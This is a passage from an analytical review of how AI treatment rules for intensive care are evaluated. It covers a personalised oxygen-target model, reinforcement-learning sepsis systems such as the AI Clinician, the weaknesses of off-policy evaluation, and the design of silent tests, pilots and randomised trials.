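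The oxygen model did less well on a second measure, the C-for-benefit. To calculate it, analysts pair patients with similar predicted effects, one from each randomised group. A pair counts as harm if only the patient with the lower target died, as benefit if only the other patient died, and as no effect otherwise. The C-for-benefit is the probability that, of two pairs with different results, the pair that did worse with the lower target was also predicted to do worse with it. A model with no predictive ability would score 0.5, and even a perfect model would score well below 1, because most deaths in an ICU have nothing to do with the oxygen target. The oxygen model scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.60, which includes the score for no predictive ability.

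Patients the model predicted would do better with the lower target had a median age of 67, compared with 57 for those predicted to do better with the higher one. Over half had a brain injury, compared with about a quarter of the other group. The other group more often had sepsis or lung disease, and their median heart rate was 102 beats a minute, compared with 80.

### How large the gain would be

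The result that drew most attention was Buell and colleagues' estimate that deaths would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (interval 1.9 to 10.9) if every ICU-ROX patient had received the target the model predicted to be best, instead of a randomly assigned one. In an accompanying editorial, *Your Mileage May Vary* (2024), the critical care specialist Derek Angus called the consequences "staggering" if the results were true and generalisable. UChicago Medicine quotes the passage in *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators*.

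The death counts in the table suggest that the real improvement would be about half the published figure. Treatment is matched if it agrees with the model's recommendation and mismatched if it doesn't. With matched treatment, 32.7 per cent of patients died where the model favoured the lower target and 19.9 per cent where it favoured the higher. Including the middle third of patients, of whom 28.6 per cent died whichever target they got, gives an overall death rate of 27.1 per cent. The same calculation for mismatched treatment gives about 33.4 per cent, and the gap of 6.4 points is the published figure.

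But ICU-ROX did not systematically give patients the wrong target. By chance, about half already had matched treatment, so the model could not have improved their care. In the whole trial, 291 of 965 patients died, or 30.2 per cent. Lowering that to 27.1 per cent would be a reduction of about 3 points. The paper's main text gives no formula for the 6.4, so its definition may differ in some detail, but the counts do not support a reduction of that size from the deaths that occurred. Martin and Grocott (2025) accept the figure without question in *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, writing that individualised targets could have reduced mortality by 6.4 per cent among participants in both trials.

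Three fewer deaths per hundred patients would still be a remarkable result for a change that costs almost nothing, but EXPRESS would probably be unable to detect an effect that small.

A better comparison for the model is the best rule that needs no model, which in ICU-ROX was to give everyone the higher target. About 29 per cent of patients died with that target, and the model's choices would have lowered this by about 2 points. All of that gain comes from the patients for whom the model favoured the lower target, because everyone else would have had the same treatment or done equally well with either. In those patients, the interval for the lower target's effect ran from 16.5 points fewer deaths to 4.3 points more. A treatment rule is useful only if some patients need more oxygen and others need less, and ICU-ROX provides fairly good evidence for the first but much weaker evidence for the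 second.

In the model's defense, an interval that crosses zero is expected for one third of the patients in a small trial. The test across all the thirds uses more of the data, and it was significant. However, that test would also be significant if the lower target seriously harmed some patients and had no effect on the rest. In that case, hospitals could drop the lower target and wouldn't need a model.

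### Reasons for doubt

The two trials defined "lower" and "higher" oxygen targets differently. PILOT used separate targets of 88 to 92 per cent and 96 to 100 per cent. In ICU-ROX, the lower group's range was 91 to 96 per cent and the higher group's was 91 to 100 per cent, so two patients in different groups could have had identical saturations. This mismatch would normally weaken a real signal, and the fact that the pattern still appeared counts in the model's favour. But such a modest difference in treatment seems unlikely to have caused 13 extra deaths per hundred patients, and the true effect is probably nearer the lower end of its interval.

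UK-ROX gives another reason to expect a smaller effect. If its patients had fallen into the same three groups, with the same effects, the low target would have caused about 2.4 extra deaths per hundred patients, more than the upper limit of 2.0 in the trial's confidence interval. The comparison is rough, because UK-ROX counted deaths up to day 90 and had a different mix of patients, a third of them with sepsis. But if the model is right that patients with sepsis often need more oxygen, including them should have made the harm larger. Martin and colleagues report that the results in sepsis and COVID-19 were in the directions that earlier research suggested, but neither difference was significant.

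The model also did worse when Buell and colleagues swapped the trials, training on ICU-ROX and testing on PILOT. They attribute this to the smaller number of patients available for training, which is plausible, since 965 is not many for a method that learns from such noisy ratios. Heart rate, age and kidney function were among the five most important inputs in both versions. But a real pattern should appear whichever trial the model is trained on, and until a larger trial provides a better training set, chance remains a possible explanation.

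The model conflicts most directly with other evidence on brain injury. Its predictions suggested that patients with brain injuries often do better with less oxygen. For injuries not caused by a lack of oxygen, an earlier subgroup analysis of ICU-ROX itself suggested the opposite. Buell and colleagues reply that a model can find combinations of characteristics that a simple subgroup analysis misses. That could explain the conflict, since the model did not favour the lower target for every patient with a brain injury. But this explanation also makes the claim harder to check, because no overall result for patients with brain injuries could refute it.

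A newer trial, LOGICAL, studied patients whose brain injuries *were* caused by a lack of oxygen. It enrolled 1,840 adults who were unconscious after a cardiac arrest, in 53 ICUs in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. Both groups had a lower limit of 90 per cent, according to ReachMD's *New Findings on Conservative Oxygen After Cardiac Arrest* (2026). In the restricted group, an alarm sounded at an upper limit of 95 per cent and staff reduced the oxygen towards ordinary air. The other group had no upper limit and always received at least 30 per cent oxygen. MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest* reports that after six months, 38.2 per cent of the restricted group were alive with a good functional outcome, against 39.7 per cent of the other group.

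Buell and colleagues had cited an earlier pooled analysis suggesting that such patients may benefit from less oxygen, and treated its agreement with their model as evidence for the model. LOGICAL removes much of that support, although it cannot rule out a benefit for particular patients within the group, for the same reason that PILOT could not. About a quarter of the patients for whom the model favoured the lower target in ICU-ROX had this kind of injury. Paul Young, who co-led LOGICAL and is also an author of the oxygen model, now says that avoiding mildly high oxygen after a cardiac arrest is unnecessary. A version of the model that still favours the lower target for many of these patients would need strong new evidence.

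### Fingertip sensors and darker skin

A fingertip sensor shines light through the skin and estimates saturation from how much the blood absorbs. The readings tend to be too high in people with darker skin, because pigment also absorbs light. This error is more dangerous when staff aim for a low saturation. If a sensor reads three points high and staff aim for 90 per cent, the patient's true saturation is 87, below the range that UK-ROX allowed. If they aim for 98, it is a harmless 95.

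The 2024 model could not correct for this because its inputs included neither skin colour nor a direct measurement of blood oxygen. It learned the effect of aiming for a given sensor reading, averaged over the patients in PILOT. For a patient whose sensor reads too high, that average would understate the danger of the lower target.

Existing trials can't show how much harm results. Only 291 (about 2 per cent) of the 14,805 patients in UK-ROX's table of ethnic groups were Black. In a group this small, the low target would have had to change the death rate by roughly 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The finding that the target's effect did not vary significantly by ethnic group is therefore little reassurance. Ethnic group is also only a rough guide to skin colour.

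Measuring oxygen in a blood sample from an artery is more accurate, and ICU staff already take these samples from ventilated patients. UK-ROX let staff depart from the target if the sensor reading and the blood result differed greatly. A trial of AI advice could go further and require the comparison before anyone acts on a recommended low target. If the sensor read three points high, staff would aim for a reading three points higher. The error can change during an illness, for instance when blood flow to the fingers falls, so staff would need to repeat the comparison after admission. Investigators could also record skin colour on a standard scale to check later whether the model's advice worked equally well for everyone.

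### Similar models in other trials

Researchers still disagree about whether methods of this kind can be trusted. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, tested 17 of them on data from two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. They trained each method on two-thirds of the patients in one trial and tested it on the remaining third, then did the same with the other trial. They also tested methods trained on each trial on patients from the other. None gave reliable predictions, even for patients from the trial it was trained on.

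One method used a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. Its C-for-benefit was 0.97 on the patients it had learned from but 0.49 on new patients, no better than chance. A method using the same kind of boosted trees as the oxygen model, though not the R-learner, fell from 0.66 to 0.49. No method scored above 0.52 on new patients, yet all of them predicted effects that varied considerably from patient to patient. The oxygen model's wide range of predictions, from 27 points of benefit to 34 of harm, is therefore not evidence that patients really differ that much.

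These results may not count against the oxygen model, for two reasons. The R-learner was not among the 17 methods, and aspirin may help most stroke patients by about the same small amount, leaving no differences for any method to detect. Chen and colleagues also tried simulated data with known effects. When those effects varied and the model had the right form, simple regression methods recovered them. Two methods built from decision trees did poorly, which is a concern because the oxygen model is also built from trees.

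Unlike these models, the oxygen model made predictions that carried over to a different trial. But the test had 965 patients, and the model's score of 0.55 (interval 0.50 to 0.60) is compatible with the 0.52 that Chen and colleagues considered inadequate. Researchers are also more likely to publish a model that works in a second trial than one that does not, so a single success is weaker evidence than its P value suggests.

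Other re-analyses of ICU trials have produced similar patterns. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, a review from August 2026, describes a re-analysis by Shah and colleagues of two sepsis trials, ProCESS and ARISE, which tested a protocol of early fluids and drugs aimed at fixed targets. Among the fifth of patients whom the model predicted would benefit least, 31 per cent died with the protocol and 23 per cent with usual care. Among the fifth predicted to benefit most, 21 per cent died with the protocol and 31 per cent with usual care. The review calls the result intriguing but calls for a prospective test. It also reports that no single part of the protocol explained the difference, so doctors have no obvious way to check the model's predictions against what they know about sepsis.

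### Using Mega-ROX as a test

Mega-ROX has about 24 times as many patients as the PILOT data used to build the 2024 model. Martin and Grocott expect data from UK-ROX and Mega-ROX to improve such models. The REVOLUTION team plans to refine its model on Mega-ROX, but patients whose data are used to train a model cannot also provide an independent test of it.

The team could therefore apply the 2024 model to the Mega-ROX patients before any retraining. If the investigators again split the patients into thirds, the margin of error in each third would shrink from about 10 percentage points to about 1.5. A 13-point harm or a 6-point benefit would then be unmistakable. The result would also show whether any patients do better with the lower target, a question ICU-ROX left open.

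To test the retrained model, the team could hold back all the patients from several countries, which would be a harder test than holding back a random sample from the same hospitals. UK-ROX could provide another test. Its investigators planned a machine-learning analysis of how the effect varied between patients, which apparently has not been published yet. Young was an investigator on both trials and, like Matthew Semler of EXPRESS, an author of the 2024 model, so it would help if statisticians from outside the group ran the test.

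More data may also show that the effect of the oxygen target hardly varies between patients. Chen and colleagues studied about 40,000 patients and still found no pattern that held up. If the same happened with oxygen, it would be better to find out before REVOLUTION enrols its first patient in 2028, while the investigators can still change the model or test a different treatment.

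## Learning from hospital records, and testing silently first

The oxygen model learned from patients in a trial that assigned treatment at random. No such trial exists for most ICU decisions. Staff adjust fluids and vasopressors every few hours, and no trial could randomise every combination of doses at every stage of an illness. But hospitals record what doctors gave and what happened next, and researchers have used these records to build treatment rules, mostly with a method called reinforcement learning. Testing these rules on old records provides much weaker evidence than it seems to, even though the rules often look far better than doctors in such tests.

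### How the AI Clinician chose doses

Reinforcement learning looks for the sequence of decisions that leads to the best final result, even if an early decision takes days to show its effect. Game-playing programs learn by trial and error. Experimenting on patients in this way would be unethical, so medical researchers use an "offline" form that learns only from past cases. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for adults with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

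A state summarizes the patient at one moment. Komorowski's team cut each record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis, and took 48 variables at each step, including vital signs, laboratory results and age. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups. Patients in the same group count as being in the same state, whatever happened to them earlier.

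An action is the treatment given during a step. The AI Clinician has five levels of each treatment, which makes 25 possible combinations.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (ml) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

The reward is the score the algorithm is designed to maximise. Here it was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no other rewards. A policy is a treatment rule, which in this case assigns one of the 25 actions to each of the 750 states.

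To find the best policy, the team counted how often patients who were in state s and received action a moved to each possible next state, s′. These frequencies give the transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a). The value of an action, Q, then follows from the values of the states it may lead to:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states. R(s′) is the reward for reaching one of them, and the last term is the value of the best action there. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward counts for 1 per cent less with each step of delay. A computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing appreciably, and the policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limits the influence of chance events.

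The AI Clinician was trained on 17,083 ICU admissions at one Boston hospital and tested on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American ICUs. The estimated value of its policy was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. If one ignores the discount, those scores correspond to death rates of about 8 and 22 per cent. The second figure is higher than the 16.4 per cent who died in hospital, partly because discounting shrinks the scores. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17. Patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

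A gain that large should raise suspicion. Komorowski and colleagues noted that every attempt over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

### Why the records mislead

As with oxygen, sicker patients get more fluid and more vasopressor, so the records link both treatments to death.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard algorithm to 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. In the records, most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died. Almost none had gone untreated, so the data didn't show how badly they would have done without treatment, and the algorithm rated leaving them untreated above treatments with a known high death rate.

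Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found the same bias against aggressive treatment in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. Their system identifies options that are rare in the data and offers doctors several options instead of one.

The bias can also lead an algorithm to recommend too much treatment. When Gottesman's team limited an algorithm to deciding when to put patients on a ventilator, it recommended ventilators noticeably more often than doctors did. It had identified the patients who needed more care, but a ventilator was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

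Analysts can adjust for what staff wrote down. Unrecorded reasons for a decision, such as a patient looking grey, are harder to account for, because no calculation can show whether something important is missing from the records.

The choice of states can change the treatment advice. Gottesman's team sorted the same data into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The treatment rules from the last four runs matched the first run's rule on 26 per cent of treatment choices.

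### Scoring a rule that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation means estimating from old records how patients would have fared under a treatment rule that nobody followed. The usual method, importance sampling, relies on patients whose doctors happened to make the same choices as the rule. It gives each patient a weight:

w = product over all decisions of (probability that the rule makes this choice ÷ probability that doctors make it)

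If the rule always makes one definite choice, a single disagreement between the rule and the doctors reduces a patient's weight to zero. Patients whose treatment matched the rule throughout get a large weight if doctors rarely treat such patients that way, because each of them represents many others.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, each patient faces three decisions. Doctors usually do what the rule recommends for the half who are stable and something else for the half who are unstable.

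| | Stable patients | Unstable patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that doctors agree with the rule at each decision | 80% | 20% |
| Expected number who match at all three | 256 | 4 |
| Weight of each match | 1.95 | 125 |
| Total weight | 500 | 500 |

The four unstable patients account for half the total weight. If 10 per cent of the matched stable patients die and none of the four does, the estimated death rate for all 1,000 patients is 5 per cent. One death among the four raises it to 17.5 per cent, and two raise it to 30 per cent. A common measure of precision, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 16, which means the 1,000 records give an estimate about as precise as one from 16 patients who had all followed the rule.

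More decisions make this worse. With 13 decisions, about 27 stable patients would still match the rule at every decision, but almost certainly no unstable patients would. The weighted form of the method, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients, would then estimate the death rate at 10 per cent, however many unstable patients would die under the rule.

Much the same happens with real data. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman's test set had any weight under the learned rule. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight. In one of the analyses, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared better than every alternative, because it could be judged only on patients who had not needed either.

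For the evaluation, Komorowski's team changed their rule so that it took the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and another action the remaining 1 per cent. When a doctor's choice differs from the recommendation, the patient's statistical weight then shrinks but doesn't fall to zero. But if the 1 per cent is divided evenly among 24 other actions, and doctors choose a particular one of them half the time, a single choice of that action still cuts the weight to less than a thousandth of its previous value.

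The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own learned rule, and found the same pattern. A rule that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone gave similar curves, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. Most of the recommended doses were small compared with what the sickest patients received, so the patients with large gaps were mainly those who were very ill.

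Gottesman's paper came out five months before the AI Clinician. Three of its authors, including Komorowski, also worked on the AI Clinician, so the team knew about these problems when they published it.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The sharpest public criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues at Emory University. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models Komorowski's team built. They attributed this partly to the patients, nearly two-thirds of whom never received a vasopressor, and partly to importance sampling. Under that method, a death despite good care counted against the doctors but hardly counted against the AI Clinician if it had recommended something different, so its policy was barely tested on the hardest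 cases.

Jeter's team also built their own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. It scored well, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during hours when blood pressure was below 65 mmHg, the usual minimum in sepsis.

The reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), is convincing on several points. The critics used different patients and a different model, so their results don't show how the AI Clinician would behave. One patient's chart proves little, especially when that patient's doctors had themselves tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. The original paper had called for prospective testing, and the reply describes the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly.

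Its defence of the evaluation is weaker. Komorowski and colleagues explain that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, since the method discards everyone who received a drug. That is correct, but it means the method can give an excellent score to a policy that would kill many people. They add that the AI Clinician can't have the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This answers the charge that the rule had learned to do nothing, but it doesn't show that the patients given the most weight were typical. Showing that would require publishing how the weights were distributed.

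They also report a simulation in which their model, following the doctors' choices, predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent in the data. The match shows that the model reproduces outcomes under the doctors' choices, but it gives little evidence of what would happen under different treatment.

### Four hours is a long time

Both sides largely agreed that the AI Clinician's four-hour steps were long for vasopressors, which act within minutes. A patient's blood pressure could collapse, a doctor could start the drug, and the pressure could recover, all within one step. Jeter and colleagues explained that the summary of that step might then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, from which an algorithm could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski's team conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available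 data.

Many later sepsis models kept the four-hour step. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared several step lengths and got the best and most stable results with one or two hours. But shorter steps mean more decisions per patient, so there are fewer patients whose recorded treatment matches a rule at every step, and importance sampling becomes less reliable.

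Dividing patient records into regular time steps of any length may cause problems, because staff don't make decisions on a timetable. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, found that models trained on fixed intervals adapted poorly when the timing became unpredictable. Standard retrospective tests missed this weakness because they divided the test data into the same intervals. A model could therefore pass all of these tests and still fail at the bedside in a trial.

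### When to start vasopressin

More recent work addresses narrower questions. In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low despite fluids. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add it. The study, called OVISS, covered 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. The team trained the model on 3,608 of these patients and kept the rest for testing, according to a summary from the European intensive care society (ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025).

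The model recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31 per cent. It recommended starting the drug a median of four hours after shock began instead of five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Lesnick, who summarised the results for the site JournalFeed, reports that treatment in line with the model was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a patient with a 40 per cent risk of dying, that would mean a risk of about 35 per cent.

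OVISS improved on the AI Clinician by using one-hour steps and a single yes-or-no decision, and by testing on patients from several independent databases. But Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the data didn't include antibiotic treatment or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They cite an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor linked to both vasopressin use and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 would be enough to explain the whole result. Prompt, effective antibiotics could plausibly be such a factor if the doctors who gave them also tended to start vasopressin early.

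The reward is also a concern because the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. Over a stay of up to 120 hourly steps, more than twenty reductions could outweigh a death. Vasopressin makes these reductions easier because it also raises blood pressure. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a penalty for death that the smaller rewards combined can't exceed.

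It is also unclear whether the decision needs AI. A model that recommends a drug for 87 per cent of patients is close to a rule that gives it to everyone. Kalimouttou's team did compare it with simple rules, but these started vasopressin late, for example at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7. Murray's team suggest 0.25 as a fairer comparison. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial called VASSPR, which is comparing starting vasopressin at a total vasopressor dose equivalent to 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine. If early vasopressin saves lives, VASSPR may show it without machine learning, and an AI system would then have to beat the better of the two thresholds.

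Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs give a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Most did not test individual timing, so the OVISS finding could still be correct. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in clinical settings before expanding nationally. A randomised comparison should come between those two steps.

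### VentPilot

VentPilot, published in October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. Its developers, at hospitals in South Korea and the United States, combined reinforcement learning with the preferences of ICU doctors. They built the system using records from 3,002 adults and tested it on records from another 283 in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care more closely matched the recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo, according to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

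As the title suggests, these figures do not estimate what VentPilot would achieve, because nobody assigned patients to treatment that followed its advice. The developers weighted the patients to make the groups more alike, but weighting corrects only for differences that staff recorded. A recovering patient, for example, needs less support. If the doctor turns the ventilator down and the system advises the same, the patient's care matches the advice and the patient soon leaves the ventilator, but recovery explains both. The larger figure also comes from the smaller group, at the hospital whose team helped to build the system.

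A separate analysis, fitted Q-evaluation, also favoured VentPilot over the doctors. It uses a model to estimate the total reward a policy would earn, so it avoids relying on a few perfectly matched patients, but it can't restore information missing from the records. The developers rightly call for clinical evaluation.

### Silent mode

Some checks on old data can show that a rule isn't ready for a randomised trial, but none can replace the trial. These checks matter for the oxygen model too, because good training data don't guarantee that software will work on a ward.

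In silent mode, a system runs on live patient data without showing its output to staff. This exposes differences between the tidy records used for training and the data available at the bedside. For example, the AI Clinician used some laboratory results from the moment staff took the blood, but in live use those results would arrive later, and no doctor could have seen them at that moment. A silent run also shows how often a sensor drops out, a unit of measurement changes, or the system produces no recommendation.

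In the REVOLUTION trial, clinicians will enter patient data themselves, so a silent test would require staff to fill in the form for a few weeks without seeing the recommendations. This would be tedious, but it would show how often typing errors change the recommended oxygen level.

In silent mode, investigators can run the rule again on each patient's corrected record. The trial should wait if the recommendation changes in more than a small share of patients, fixed beforehand at perhaps 2 per cent, or if failures cluster in one hospital or one kind of patient. Silent mode cannot show whether the advice helps, because nobody follows it. Comparing deaths between patients whose care happened to match the advice and those whose care did not would repeat VentPilot's problem with newer data.

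### Reviewing the extreme recommendations

Reviewers should look at the recommendations that differ most from what doctors did and those with the fewest precedents, because a random sample will mostly contain unremarkable ones. In 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time, so a review could begin with the other 237. Experienced clinicians would judge these recommendations mixed with real decisions by doctors, without knowing which were which, so that their opinion of AI doesn't affect their verdict.

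Developers can also change one measurement and see how the output changes. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, so rising lactate is usually a reason to look for more effective treatment. A November 2026 conference abstract listed by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) describes a stress test in which a sepsis model reduced the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. According to the abstract, standard measures check only how well a model imitates recorded behaviour and cannot detect this kind of fault.

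Reviewers can recognise plainly dangerous advice, but they can't tell whether unusual advice is better than their own. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice based on the AI Clinician, calls the influence of sepsis treatments on individual outcomes "largely unknowable". Even if reviewers find no dangerous recommendations among 300 chosen at random, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. A dangerous recommendation should block the trial until the developers have found its cause, because forbidding only that output would leave the fault to reappear in other patients.

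### Simulation, on computers and with staff

Some developers test a rule on digital twins, which are computer models adjusted to behave like particular patients. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used them to check a system that sets ventilators. Developers can try settings on a digital twin that would be unethical to try on a person. But testing a rule in the same simulator used to tune it provides no independent confirmation, because its success may depend on the simulator's errors. A rule that causes injury in a credible simulation should not advance, and good results justify only the next stage of testing.

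Simulation tests how clinicians use the system. ICU teams treat invented patients with the system on screen, and the investigators deliberately make some of its recommendations wrong. This shows whether staff misread the display, whether they notice the errors, and how long they take to notice them. However, participants know they are being watched, so they may be more alert than a tired team caring for several patients overnight. If, even in simulation, they carry out planted errors that would seriously harm a real patient, the investigators should redesign the display or add a second check before enrolling anyone.

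### A small supervised pilot

A pilot is the first stage at which the AI's advice can change a patient's treatment. It can start in one ICU with a few patients at a time, and a senior clinician can confirm each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

The pilot shows whether the AI's advice arrives in time, how often staff follow it, and whether it changes treatment. If doctors reject most of the advice, or would have done the same without it, a trial of thousands of patients will compare two groups that received rather similar care, as UK-ROX did. In that case, the investigators should fix the problem or choose a different treatment decision for the AI to guide.

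A pilot is too small to show whether the rule saves lives. With 50 patients in each group and a death rate of about 30 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points either way. An encouraging difference therefore doesn't justify skipping the main trial or making it smaller. Safety figures are nearly as uncertain. Even if none of 50 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 6 per cent. Independent clinicians should therefore review every death and serious complication individually. If they attribute one to advice that staff followed correctly, the main trial should not begin until the developers have changed the rule.

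The changed rule needs to go through the earlier checks again, because a correction for one kind of patient can alter the advice for others. The same applies to retraining on new data, as REVOLUTION's team plans to do with Mega-ROX. The trial should use the version that passed the checks.

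## Designing the comparison: control group, unit of randomisation and numbers

Once a pilot has shown that staff can use the advice, the main trial has to test whether more patients survive because of it, and the answer depends heavily on the comparison. The same oxygen model could appear to save six lives per hundred patients or fewer than two, depending on what treatment the control group receives. If investigators randomise whole ICUs, a trial of 24,000 patients can provide no more information than one that randomises 2,500 patients individually.

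### What the control group gets

Comparing the model with usual care, as in REVOLUTION and EXPRESS, tests whether patients would do better with the system than they do now, which a hospital would want to know before installing it. The comparison covers the whole strategy, including the form staff fill in, the reminder to set a target, and each doctor's decision to accept or reject the advice.

A comparison with usual care does not test whether the model is accurate. Suppose the higher target saves three lives per hundred patients treated, regardless of which patients receive it, and doctors without the model use it for half of their patients. If doctors followed a model that recommended it for 80 per cent of patients, picked at random, they would save 0.9 more lives per hundred than usual care. Readers would conclude that the model can identify which patients benefit from the higher target,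 when a notice telling staff to use it for everyone would have saved 1.5 more. An accurate model can also fail to improve on usual care if doctors ignore it or already choose what it recommends.

Usual care changes over time, too. The Mega-ROX results should be public before REVOLUTION starts in 2028. If they favour one oxygen target, doctors in the control group will probably adopt it, which would leave less for the model to improve. The investigators can't prevent this, but they can record the oxygen levels of control patients throughout the trial.

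A fixed protocol gives every control patient the same target. Both groups then get the same alarms and attention, so a difference in deaths has to come from tailoring the target to the patient. This comparison is a harder test for the model, and arguably a more useful one, since a single target for everyone needs no software. But the investigators have to pick that target, and a poor choice would make the model look better than it is.

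The most direct test of accuracy is to assign the two targets at random. The model makes a recommendation for every patient, nobody sees it, and the investigators later compare patients whose treatment matched the recommendation with those whose treatment did not. Buell and colleagues made this comparison after the fact with ICU-ROX. PANTHER, an Australian trial in severe lung inflammation, has a similar design, with a bedside blood test in place of a model. According to Monash University's *Clinical trial to test treatments for acute respiratory distress syndrome awarded $2.3m*, staff will sort up to 200 patients by which of two types of inflammation they have and randomise them to one of two drugs or usual care.

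If a trial randomly assigns patients to one of two treatment targets, researchers can reuse its data to test any later rule for choosing between those targets. A trial that compares a model's advice with usual care tests only that model. However, random assignment gives about half the patients the target that the model predicts is worse for them, which is hard to defend once there is good evidence for the model. This design also doesn't show whether doctors would follow the model's advice.

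The ICU-ROX death counts show how much the choice matters.

| Control group | Question | Control deaths | Model's apparent gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Would installing the model save lives? | Depends on what doctors choose | Unknown |
| Higher target for everyone | Does tailoring beat a single target? | 28.9% | 1.8 |
| Either target, at random | Does the model beat chance? | 30.2% | 3.1 |
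| Mismatched treatment only | Can the model tell patients apart? | 33.4% | 6.4 |

A control group labelled "usual care" may get treatment that differs from usual care. In Mega-ROX, staff had to give control patients at least 30 per cent oxygen while they were on a ventilator, according to ANZCTR's *The Mega Randomised Registry Trial Comparing Conservative vs. Liberal OXygenation Targets*. The rule kept the two groups' oxygen treatment different, but some control patients would otherwise have breathed ordinary air.

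### Randomising patients, doctors or days

Mega-ROX randomised individual patients. A secure website assigned each patient to a group only after staff had confirmed eligibility, so nobody could exclude a patient because of their upcoming assignment. Randomising individuals also gives the most precise result for a given number of patients.

Randomising individual patients in a trial of AI advice risks contamination, in which staff learn the AI's rule and apply it to control patients. A doctor who has seen recommendations for fifty patients may notice that those with sepsis and a fast heartbeat usually get the higher target, and may start choosing it for similar patients in the control group. Copying this main pattern may capture much of the benefit, even though nobody could reproduce a model with more than a dozen inputs in their head.

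Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, point out that contamination predictably shrinks the difference between the groups. If a share c of control patients are treated as if they had the model, the difference falls to (1 − c) of its true size, and the trial needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that about one in eight control patients in trials of mental health treatments got the treatment under test. That much contamination would raise the number of patients needed by 31 per cent. Psychotherapy is very different from AI advice in critical care, so a trial of such advice should measure its own contamination. Investigators can run the model for control patients without showing doctors its recommendations, then check whether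 the doctors' choices drift towards them.

Another common remedy in the mental health trials was to have each clinician provide only one of the treatments. This works when each client sees one therapist, but ICU staff share patients. A doctor with the model may set a target in the afternoon and hand the patient to a doctor without it in the evening, while nurses who work with both adjust the oxygen.

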